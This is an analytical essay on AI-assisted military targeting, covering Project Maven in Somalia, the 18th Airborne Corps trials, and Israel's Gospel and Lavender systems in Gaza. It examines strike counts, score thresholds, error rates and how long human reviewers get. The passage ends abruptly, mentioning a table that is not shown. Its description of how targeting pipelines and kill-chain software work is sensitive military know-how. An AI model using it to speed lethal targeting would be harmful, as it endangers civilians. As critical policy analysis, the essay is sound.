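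If the number of strikes grows, total harm can rise even if each strike becomes safer. For example, if one strike in five harms civilians, 100 strikes will include 20 harmful ones. If the risk per strike halves but the number of strikes triples, 30 strikes will harm civilians.

Dorsey and Moffett think that AI pushes in this direction by turning associations and unusual behaviour into grounds for attack. A car that moves oddly can become a target, as can a building that houses both civilians and suspected militants. They expect "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". They also say that states increasingly accept a certain level of expected civilian harm and skip the slower precautions that the law requires first. An article in Tech Policy Press says more bluntly that companies claim to sell precision but actually sell killing at scale.

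Military units can want more targets without AI. Suchman cites Jon Lindsay's account of working with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province, where the targeting process reinforced the unit's existing preference for raids and strikes. Software that finds more candidate targets would give such a unit more opportunities for both. A headquarters that needed more reasons to hold fire could use the same software quite differently.

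### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published a report that tried to find out what happened to civilians when the US military began using Maven in a war. According to Manson, the military introduced the software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

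Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before the software's introduction with those from the two years after. Airwars builds these records from official statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's version. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

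| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 additional deaths.

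The change in the rate is also the less certain of the two findings. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and four more harmful strikes in the earlier period would have closed the gap, so chance could explain it. The comparison also depends on where the two periods are divided. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) mentions an alleged strike at Illimey in early December 2017 that witnesses said killed five civilians. Five deaths are a fifth of the earlier total, so the results would differ depending on which period included such an incident.

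The analysis counts at least 104 civilian deaths across its two periods, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page on the whole campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91. That page includes only deaths that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting at least "fair", so the newer analysis probably uses a broader definition of civilian harm that includes weaker allegations. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, has defended its assessments by saying that it has intelligence methods that outside groups lack.

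A much bigger difficulty is that the war changed in 2017. The Intercept (2019) reports that in March President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era limits on strikes. Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. These changes could have produced many more strikes, and more dangerous ones, without AI. The "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones.

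The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so nobody outside can compare those strikes with others in the same months that did not use it. That comparison would be a much better test. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The main finding of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support this finding, but they do not show that Maven increased the harm, and they cannot rule out that deaths would have risen further without it. Asked about the findings, a Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, a claim the available data cannot confirm.

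The military may be unable to check the claim either. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped identify targets for that night's attacks, which hit more than 85 targets. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI in the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then said the command had "no way of knowing". Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

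## How Maven Smart System changes the order of work

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to get through more drone video. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a congressional subcommittee that intelligence analysts had typically spent 16-hour days watching video for small signs of a threat (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers hoped that image models could point analysts to the moments worth watching. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which sells software for combining and analysing data, then became the main industry partner.

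Over the next few years the project moved from studying video to choosing targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the platform came about, reports that the Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to the project. Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, wanted to connect intelligence with operations, and found officers who wanted the same at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. Money and technology meant for intelligence analysis went to the Corps' artillery instead, which caused friction with the intelligence community. Stanley now says that the best image models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow of PowerPoint slides". He sees the breakthrough as building the technology around how people make decisions.

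The result was Maven Smart System, which staff can use to take a target from detection to strike. "Maven" alone still refers to the wider programme, which includes the image models.

### One vehicle on the platform

Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle beside the warehouse from the earlier example, 150 metres from the clinic. It might be a rocket launcher. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir documents to describe the steps staff would take.

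The platform starts by merging data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Manson, and users see them on a single map. Before the platform, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said in March 2026 that they had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Copying by hand introduced mistakes, but the person copying a report had to look at it and might notice its date. On a merged map, last year's informant report could appear beside this morning's photograph, and a user who never opens the report may not realise how old it is.

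Computer vision then draws a yellow box around the vehicle and labels it. People used to search the material themselves, and much of it went unwatched. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The software can examine far more images, but it can also box the wrong object or miss a real launcher. A missed launcher is harder to catch than a wrong box, because an analyst who works through the boxes has no reason to look at the rest of the picture.

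An analyst confirms or rejects the system's label. Previously, whoever found the vehicle also had to decide what it was. Now the screen already shows an answer, which is quicker to check but also easier to accept, so a lorry loaded with drainpipes could be mistaken for a launcher. *Kill Chain*, Kevin T. Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy, draws on product demonstrations and training material to describe how three clicks then turn a point on the map into a formal detection and send it into a pipeline. The screen has a column for each stage, and targets move across it from left to right.

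The Corps' exercises also include a step for filtering out unlawful targets, and the chain of command has to approve the strike request. CSIS's account of the public demonstrations goes straight from detecting the target to choosing a weapon, so it is hard to tell when a lawyer would review the target.

Staff used to match munitions to targets by hand. The platform now ranks the available aircraft and launchers, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If one aircraft is 6 minutes away with a large bomb and another is 14 minutes away with a small one, a list sorted by time puts the large bomb first, even though the small one is much safer for the clinic. The platform may well consider other factors, but any that its designers left out will not affect the ranking. An out-of-date record of what an aircraft is carrying would also distort the ranking.

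A person then orders the strike from the same screen. Without the platform, the Army's staff sought and granted permission manually, with plenty of opportunities for error. Sending the coordinates digitally removes typing mistakes, but if the location is wrong, the weapon still receives the wrong coordinates. Baker writes that, depending on who is using the platform, the target either goes to another officer for approval or moves directly to execution. Fewer people therefore see a mislabelled lorry when it moves directly to execution.

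Finally, sensors record the result, and staff can store the damage assessment on the platform instead of assembling it from separate systems. Video can show that the vehicle is burning but may not show what it was. If a lorry was mislabelled as a launcher and analysts rely on that label, they will record a destroyed launcher.

The US Air Force made a similar mistake in the Vietnam War, when it scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and bombed where computers predicted that lorries would be. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 lorries, but reconnaissance flights could not find the wrecks. The CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of lorries believed to exist in all of North Vietnam.

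### Trials with the 18th Airborne Corps

The Corps' first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, "did not go especially well", Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. A soldier quoted in Probasco's earlier study said, more crudely, that the technology didn't work. The aim at that stage was modest. The Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises began with software that searched images of a wide area for potential targets and passed them digitally to a unit that could fire, General John Cogbill said in remarks reported by MeriTalk (2024). According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the platform sent its first fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test.

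Developers then worked in 90-day cycles, in which they changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and engineers sitting beside the soldiers collected complaints. Each exercise series started with simple simulations and ended with live rounds fired at practice targets. By 2022 the platform was central to the Corps' targeting, and by 2023 US forces in Qatar were using it to generate fire missions in real operations.

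Probasco also found that soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, and that operators switched off algorithms that had got worse. This is good evidence that people can catch a failing model, at least when they know what the right answer looks like and its developers are present. It is less clear that a tired crew would do so during a war, or that anyone would notice a model that failed only on unusual objects.

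General Erik Kurilla, who commanded the Corps in the early years, judged the developers by how efficient targeting had become and left them free to change the software. That freedom helps explain why the platform improved so quickly. Because he judged them by efficiency, everyone worked towards it.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco reports the best-known result of the exercises, writing that the Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The Corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

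Probasco gives no source for the figure of 2,000 and does not define "performance", which could mean speed, the number of targets or the share of strikes that hit the right target. The study leaves out operational details because the platform is still in use. The Corps supplied data and worked with the researchers under a formal agreement, so the study's favorable finding is not fully independent of the Corps.

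Some later accounts make a stronger claim. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write in 2026 that 20 people accomplished what had "required a team of 2,000", counting the staff that the old cell benefited from as the team itself. Baker describes the 2,000 as the people who worked on targeting for the entire theatre of war. CSET's *MWI Podcast* (2024), a page that summarises the original study, limits the claim to artillery.

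The 2003 team that Orban described had 25 members. If those 25 were the cell itself, the other 2,000 or so were probably the wider staff who supplied it with intelligence, planning and aircraft. The Corps' 20 also had support, which nobody has counted in the comparison.

| | 2003 cell | 18th Airborne Corps |
|---|---|---|
| People in the cell | 25, in Orban's report | About 20 |
| People behind the cell | More than 2,000, according to Probasco | No published count; at least 21 companies helped build the software |
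| Main task | Finding aircraft to strike urgent targets | Directing artillery and other weapons |
| Setting | A war | Exercises with practice targets |

Comparing only the two cells, the saving is 5 people. Including supporting staff on just one side raises it to about 2,000. The true saving is presumably somewhere in between, and could still be very large. But the work also differed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call the air tasking cycle "significantly more complex" than the Army's targeting cycle. In an exercise, the organisers also know what the targets are, no family moves into a target building overnight, and nobody dies if the cell picks the wrong target.

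Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If that were true of 2,000 people, their analysis would amount to the full-time work of 60. Even if software did all the gathering, 20 people could do the remaining work only by analysing faster, handling easier targets or analysing each target less thoroughly. Cukor's figure was an offhand remark about intelligence work, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that clerical savings alone may not explain a hundredfold reduction in staff.

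The 2003 operation is also an odd standard for quality, given its failed strikes on Iraqi leaders, and some of its better results came from slowing down. Baker cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre, where British and American officers took turns leading shifts. The British officers worked under tighter rules and reconsidered risks more methodically before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The rules may explain this as much as the pace, and the shifts may have handled different targets. Even so, a ranking based only on time to a decision would have put the British shifts below the American ones.

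### A thousand decisions an hour

Army leaders "hope" that firing units using Maven Smart System will make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", according to Probasco's study. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes the platform as helping a commander to process 1,000 tactical decisions. The figure is an ambition, and it includes decisions to reject targets as well as to approve them, so 1,000 decisions could lead to anywhere from no strikes to 1,000.

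Baker calculates that 1,000 decisions an hour leaves 3.6 seconds for each, or 72 seconds if 20 people share the work. The 72-second figure assumes that each target needs only one person and that nobody in the cell does anything else. If an analyst, a lawyer and an officer each had to review every target, they would have 24 seconds each per target. The Army may intend to spread the decisions over more people, since the aim refers to firing units and not to a single cell.

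The proportion of rejections matters even more. Suppose the 20 people dismiss 950 targets in 30 seconds each, because most are obviously tractors or old wrecks. That would leave over 14 minutes for each of the remaining 50. If they dismissed only 500 at the same speed, they would have less than 2 minutes for each of the rest. A headquarters could meet its goal of 1,000 in either case, so that number is a poor guide to how carefully people are working.

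### Language models and agents

Computer vision finds objects in images, but much of what an analyst needs to know about a target is in writing. Since late 2024, Palantir has been adding large language models to Maven, starting with Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to replace after a dispute in 2026. The models can search large libraries of intelligence reports, draft summaries and propose courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson says in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. NDTV describes a Palantir demonstration in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst asks a chatbot about it.

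Baker argues that the chatbot gets too much attention, because language models do not detect targets or match weapons to them. That is probably right about the core of the platform, but the models can influence more than this suggests. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that the models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Judging intent bears much more directly on targeting than finding a file does. A summary can also change a decision by what it omits. If the informant who reported rockets in the warehouse added that he had not seen them himself but his cousin had, a two-line summary might leave that out, and only someone who opened the original would know.

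CSIS repeats a claim from Manson's book that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The source is an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which builds Maven's image models. Other reports express the gains as a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to about 1,000, and then to 5,000, or one about every 17 seconds. These output figures do not show how many of the targets were correct, or whether the people who review them also became five times faster.

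In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a newer tool that looks for options before anyone asks. It uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for a commander. Palantir and Lumbra are among the main contractors. The Pentagon says the tool does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

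An analyst using a chatbot at least chooses the question, but a commander using Agent Network may start from three options about the vehicle by the warehouse without having asked whether the vehicle matters. The options will include leaving it alone or watching it for another day only if someone designed the agents to offer those choices.

Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He was more worried about confident agents that keep no log and have no person responsible for them. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on the project said keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

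### Speed, rigour and the order of questions

CSIS takes the optimistic view that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", reasoning that people can validate the software's labels and assign further tasks on the same screen. This is convincing for data gathering, where the time saved was never spent on judgement. Stanley adds that people and machines each make mistakes and can catch one another's. But CSIS infers rigour from the presence of a validation step. It does not report how often users reject a label, which would show much more about how the step works.

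The effect on human review also depends on which stage has become faster. Stanley claims in his testimony that the platform cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours, which can still leave time for careful review. He also says that it compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", which is too short for such a review. Defense One (2026) argues that Maven lets the process move faster than people can validate its steps. Critics made much the same argument at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

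Baker's worry would remain even if people had plenty of time. A screen with fixed columns prompts staff to ask what each column requires, and a target that has passed through every column looks finished. In a Longreads extract (2026) from the Guardian version of the essay, Baker borrows Suchman's point, from a 1987 book, that plans look complete afterwards because of what they filter out.

His best example long predates Maven. During the Kosovo war in 1999, CIA analysts had the street address of a Yugoslav supply directorate but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from three outdated maps. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy, 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved there, but the military's database of facilities did not include the change. Each review relied on the one before, so several approvals rested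 on the same mistake.

On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. When asked specifically about collateral damage, he could not name a concern about it, and the strike went ahead.

The embassy case shows that the old process could fail even with slides, reviewers and plenty of time. In 1999, a call to the State Department would have been enough to check the building's current use. Jon Lindsay, who served as a naval intelligence officer in that war, found that staff had far more ways to develop a target than to check how well they had developed it. A shared platform could worsen this imbalance by moving more targets through the same narrow set of questions. But users can change the workflow, so they could reduce the imbalance by adding a column that a target cannot leave until someone has confirmed the building's current use from a source the first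 analyst did not rely on.

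## How Israel's systems produced targets in bulk in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) turned to software to find targets because it kept running out of them. In November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which quotes intelligence officers who served in earlier wars in Gaza. They said the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and had nothing of military value left to hit after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

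The next war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took some 250 hostages. Israel's air force struck targets two to four times as fast as in the earlier campaigns, but this time it did not run out of them.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
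| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The 15,000 figure comes from the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) and covers every target struck, no matter how staff found it. +972 Magazine collected the earlier counts.

### Filling the target bank

In March 2019 the IDF's intelligence directorate set up a Targets Center, the news agency JNS reports. The center's hundreds of soldiers and analysts were meant to fill a "target bank", a store of targets ready to be struck, before a war started, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a RUSI commentary by the analyst Noah Sylvia.

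Estimates of how much the software helped vary widely, even when they come from the same person. General Aviv Kochavi, then chief of staff, first said that the center produced as many targets in a month as the IDF once did in a year, a twelvefold increase. In a June 2023 interview quoted by Business Insider, he said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the May 2021 war the system produced 100 a day, and forces attacked half of them. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but it compares quiet years with 11 days of fighting, when every sensor and analyst was at work and the enemy was firing rockets.

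Striking half of 100 targets a day would come to 550 strikes over the 11 days of the 2021 war. That roughly agrees with a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, who said 450 targets were hit with the help of data science. By either figure, other methods would have supplied about two-thirds of the 1,500 targets struck in that war.

### What Gospel and Lavender do

According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished in December 2024, analysts adding to the target bank previously had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated the target.

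Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, speeds up the first part of this work for buildings and other sites. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search a shared store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. One looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging where it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Gospel gives analysts the coordinates of a suspected tunnel or launcher. If an analyst approves the suggestion, a senior officer adds it to the bank. According to +972 Magazine, Gospel also recommends strikes on the homes of suspected militants.

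Sylvia doubted early reports that Gospel produced finished targets, because software that could weigh so many kinds of evidence would be far ahead of anything else in military use. He thought it more likely that the system marked places worth a closer look and people did the remaining work. The IDF (2024) similarly describes it as a tool that suggests physical objects for an analyst to research. Sylvia (2025) later writes that Gospel and Lavender help create profiles, which staff analyse before any strike. He also mentions Fire Factory, an airstrike planning program that the IDF first used in combat in 2021.

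The Lavender system assesses people as possible targets. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six intelligence officers, reports that developers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then looked for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phones or addresses often.

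These signs can also fit people who are not militants. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One source who worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If so, some of these mistakes occurred because the developers had trained the model to look for such people.

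The officers said that other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted staff when those people entered their family homes. Staff could then mark the house for bombing.

### How the threshold sets the length of the list

Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn scores into a list. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI center said of a similar tool, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A hypothetical town shows how much this choice matters. It has 10,000 adults, 200 of whom are fighters, and a model has given each adult a score.

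| Lowest score listed | Fighters on the list | Other people on the list | Length of the list | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 8 | 88 | 91% |
| 80 | 130 | 50 | 180 | 72% |
| 70 | 160 | 240 | 400 | 40% |
| 60 | 180 | 820 | 1,000 | 18% |

The software and everyone's scores are the same in all four rows. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 92 people, 42 of whom are not fighters, so the error rate found by checking the first 88 names would be a poor estimate of the error rate among the people added.

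A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days when no targets scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said his superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets. The list of targets also grew when the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, which brought in civil defence workers and police officers.

B. said that the list peaked at 37,000 people and that the number changed all the time. A post for the Lieber Institute gives the figure as "at least 37,000", but in the original report it is a maximum.

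### What a 10 per cent error rate means

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90 per cent accurate, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without checking the evidence behind each name.

If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have identified 33,300 correctly and 3,700 wrongly. The rate comes from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower. If the sample had 400 names, for example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, which gives a range of 2,600 to 4,800 people wrongly listed. These figures count people wrongly listed, not people killed, because nobody has published how many of the people on the list Israel attacked. They also exclude relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on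 correctly identified militants.

The list's real accuracy could easily have been below 90 per cent. The checkers were looking for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, so an affiliated person might not have been a fighter. The sample would also overstate the list's accuracy if the list was made at a lower threshold. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, fewer than the 33,300 correct names that 90 per cent accuracy would require. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the list could have become less accurate as it grew.

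RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports no indication of a process for correcting the model while in use. Without such a process, a man listed because of his brother's old phone could stay on the list until someone happened to check.

### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejects much of this. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. UPI (2024) found this distinction unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of suspected members would in practice be a list of potential targets.

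The hardest part of the IDF's denial to accept is its claim that it does not make predictions about people. *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (Davies and McKernan, 2024) describes footage of a Unit 8200 official talking about using "data science magic powder" to help find Hamas targets. +972 Magazine also obtained lecture slides showing how a machine rates Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. The lecture was about a tool used in 2021, so it does not prove how Lavender worked in 2023, but it shows that the IDF had used this method.

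In a more detailed explanation of its procedures, last updated in October 2026, the IDF says that a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and harm to civilians. Neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the only basis for choosing a target. The IDF also says that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error.

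All of this could accurately describe the written rules even if some units ignored them. The IDF has not published how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military also credits Gospel with reducing civilian casualties, while critics call the system unproven at best. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, a journal article on the campaign, says the tools transformed the campaign's "tempo and precision", but the strike counts can support only the claim about tempo.

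### The dispute over 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about Lavender comes from B., who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He checked only that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. This check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian.

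According to the NZ Herald, vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The IDF had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said at certain times staff had to confirm only that the target was male.

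*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews, also found that units differed in how they confirmed that a man was a militant. Some officers did so only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. But superiors may not have been able to tell when an analyst had done so. A former senior official told the Post that reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

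In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their source is the same Post investigation. The review times it reports, from three minutes to five hours, undermine the claim that every review lasted seconds, but its account of officers checking only that a target was male supports what B. said about some units. Kahn and colleagues' argument about responsibility is stronger, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target is following the rules if commanders accept a 10 per cent error rate and require only a check of the person's sex.

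Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) suggests another way to reconcile some of the accounts. It compares the press reports with an analysis by Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser, and his co-author Dahan, who describe further vetting by lawyers and senior officers. An analyst could have cleared a target in seconds even if approval to strike took much longer. But later reviewers who saw only a name, an address and an estimate of civilian harm would have been unlikely to notice that the man was a police officer. Nobody outside the IDF knows how long the average review took or how much evidence each reviewer saw.

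### When approval becomes the limit

Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, complained in a 2021 book published under a pen name of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software sped up finding targets much more than approving them.

An air force can strike no more targets in a day than its staff can find and approve and its aircraft can reach. If staff can find 5 targets a day, approve 50 and send aircraft to 200, the air force can strike 5. If software then finds 500 a day, the air force can strike 50, because approval is now the limit. To strike 200, commanders must get four times as many approvals. They can add reviewers, require less work on each target, or settle in advance some of the questions that reviewers used to decide case by case.

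Israel made the second and third of these changes at the start of the war. It began requiring only one source, instead of two, to support a Lavender prediction. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, it also issued an order that, Kingsley reports, let mid-ranking officers attack fighters of any rank and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars, officers could often strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit rarely reached 10. The IDF says it still weighed each strike individually, as the law requires, but it acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed.

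The attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, show the effect of the new rules. In 2014 the military telephoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on his house before bombing it, and everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 it bombed his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. Israel had known who he was for years, so the difference between the strikes was not due to how it found him.

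Estimating civilian harm also became faster. Officers could spend more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's residents, but many used a rough model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with its level before the war. If phone use had fallen to a quarter of that level, staff assumed that a building that had housed 40 people now held 10. The model did not account for dead batteries or for families crowding together for safety. American special operations officers warned the Israelis that it was badly inaccurate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

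B.'s account to +972 Magazine is the clearest evidence that approval had come to limit the number of attacks. He said that after the first week, the army lowered the permitted number of civilian deaths from 15 to five. This made it "really difficult for us to attack", because staff could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army later raised the number again. Lavender could supply plenty of names throughout, but the rule determined how many of those people the air force could attack.

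A long list could also make reviewers more careful, because they could reject a doubtful target and still have thousands of others. An officer called C. said that if the army called off an attack, staff moved on to the next target, with "another 36,000 waiting". But the army also pressed staff to keep the number of targets high. Five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues had been encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and a member of the targeting unit told +972 Magazine that the army judged its staff by how many they produced. Another source said he once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

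At first, the bombing did not depend on new targets. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days, or 537 a day, faster than the average for the first 35 days. Half were what the army called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the main purpose of bombing these was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, while the air force said every one contained a legitimate military target. Many of the 2,687 targets probably came from the pre-war target bank, which the air force largely used up within days. According to the Post's sources, Gospel then refilled the bank quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break.

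It is still unknown how many of the later strikes began with a software recommendation. On 2 November 2023 the IDF publicised a figure of 12,000 targets. The Post attributes this number to Gospel's help, while Business Insider attributes it to the whole targeting directorate. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025), which drew on internal documents and interviews, found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after the October attack.

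The timing of the Lavender strikes is disputed too. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said staff put everyone on the list into the tracking system a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza.

E. said that the army stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Two officers told the Times that by November the air force was also running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. The IDF began to conserve ammunition and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat.

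## How much time review gets and whether reviewers correct the machine

Suppose it takes ten hours to get from detecting a target to striking it, and someone spends 30 minutes of that time reviewing the software's recommendation. The review takes up 5 per cent of the total, so it wouldn't be the first thing to cut to save time. If everything else becomes 100 times faster, the other nine and a half hours shrink to less than six minutes, and the review takes up about 84 per cent of the total.

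The reviewer is working exactly as before, but anyone who wants more speed now has to get it mainly from the review. Even instantaneous software would save less than six more minutes, whereas halving the review would save 15. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, because the part of a job that nobody speeds up restricts how fast the whole job can go. Here, making the software's part 100 times faster makes the whole process only about 17 times faster.

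A headquarters could also use some of the time saved for more careful review. If it tripled the review to 90 minutes, the whole process would take about an hour and 36 minutes, which is still six times faster than before.

### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

If software recommends 1,000 targets a day and each review takes 10 minutes, the reviews add up to 167 hours of work a day. With eight-hour shifts and no breaks, the headquarters would need 21 people to do them, a team the size of the 18th Airborne Corps' whole targeting cell. If each review took an hour, it would need 125 people. These staffing numbers would double if an intelligence officer and a lawyer each had to check every target.

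Seven reviewers would also be too few in practice, because targets arrive at uneven intervals. When several arrive together, a queue forms, and reviewers who are busy nearly all the time have almost no spare time to clear it. They cannot work ahead during a lull because the next targets have not arrived yet. The table uses a standard queueing model, in which targets arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others.

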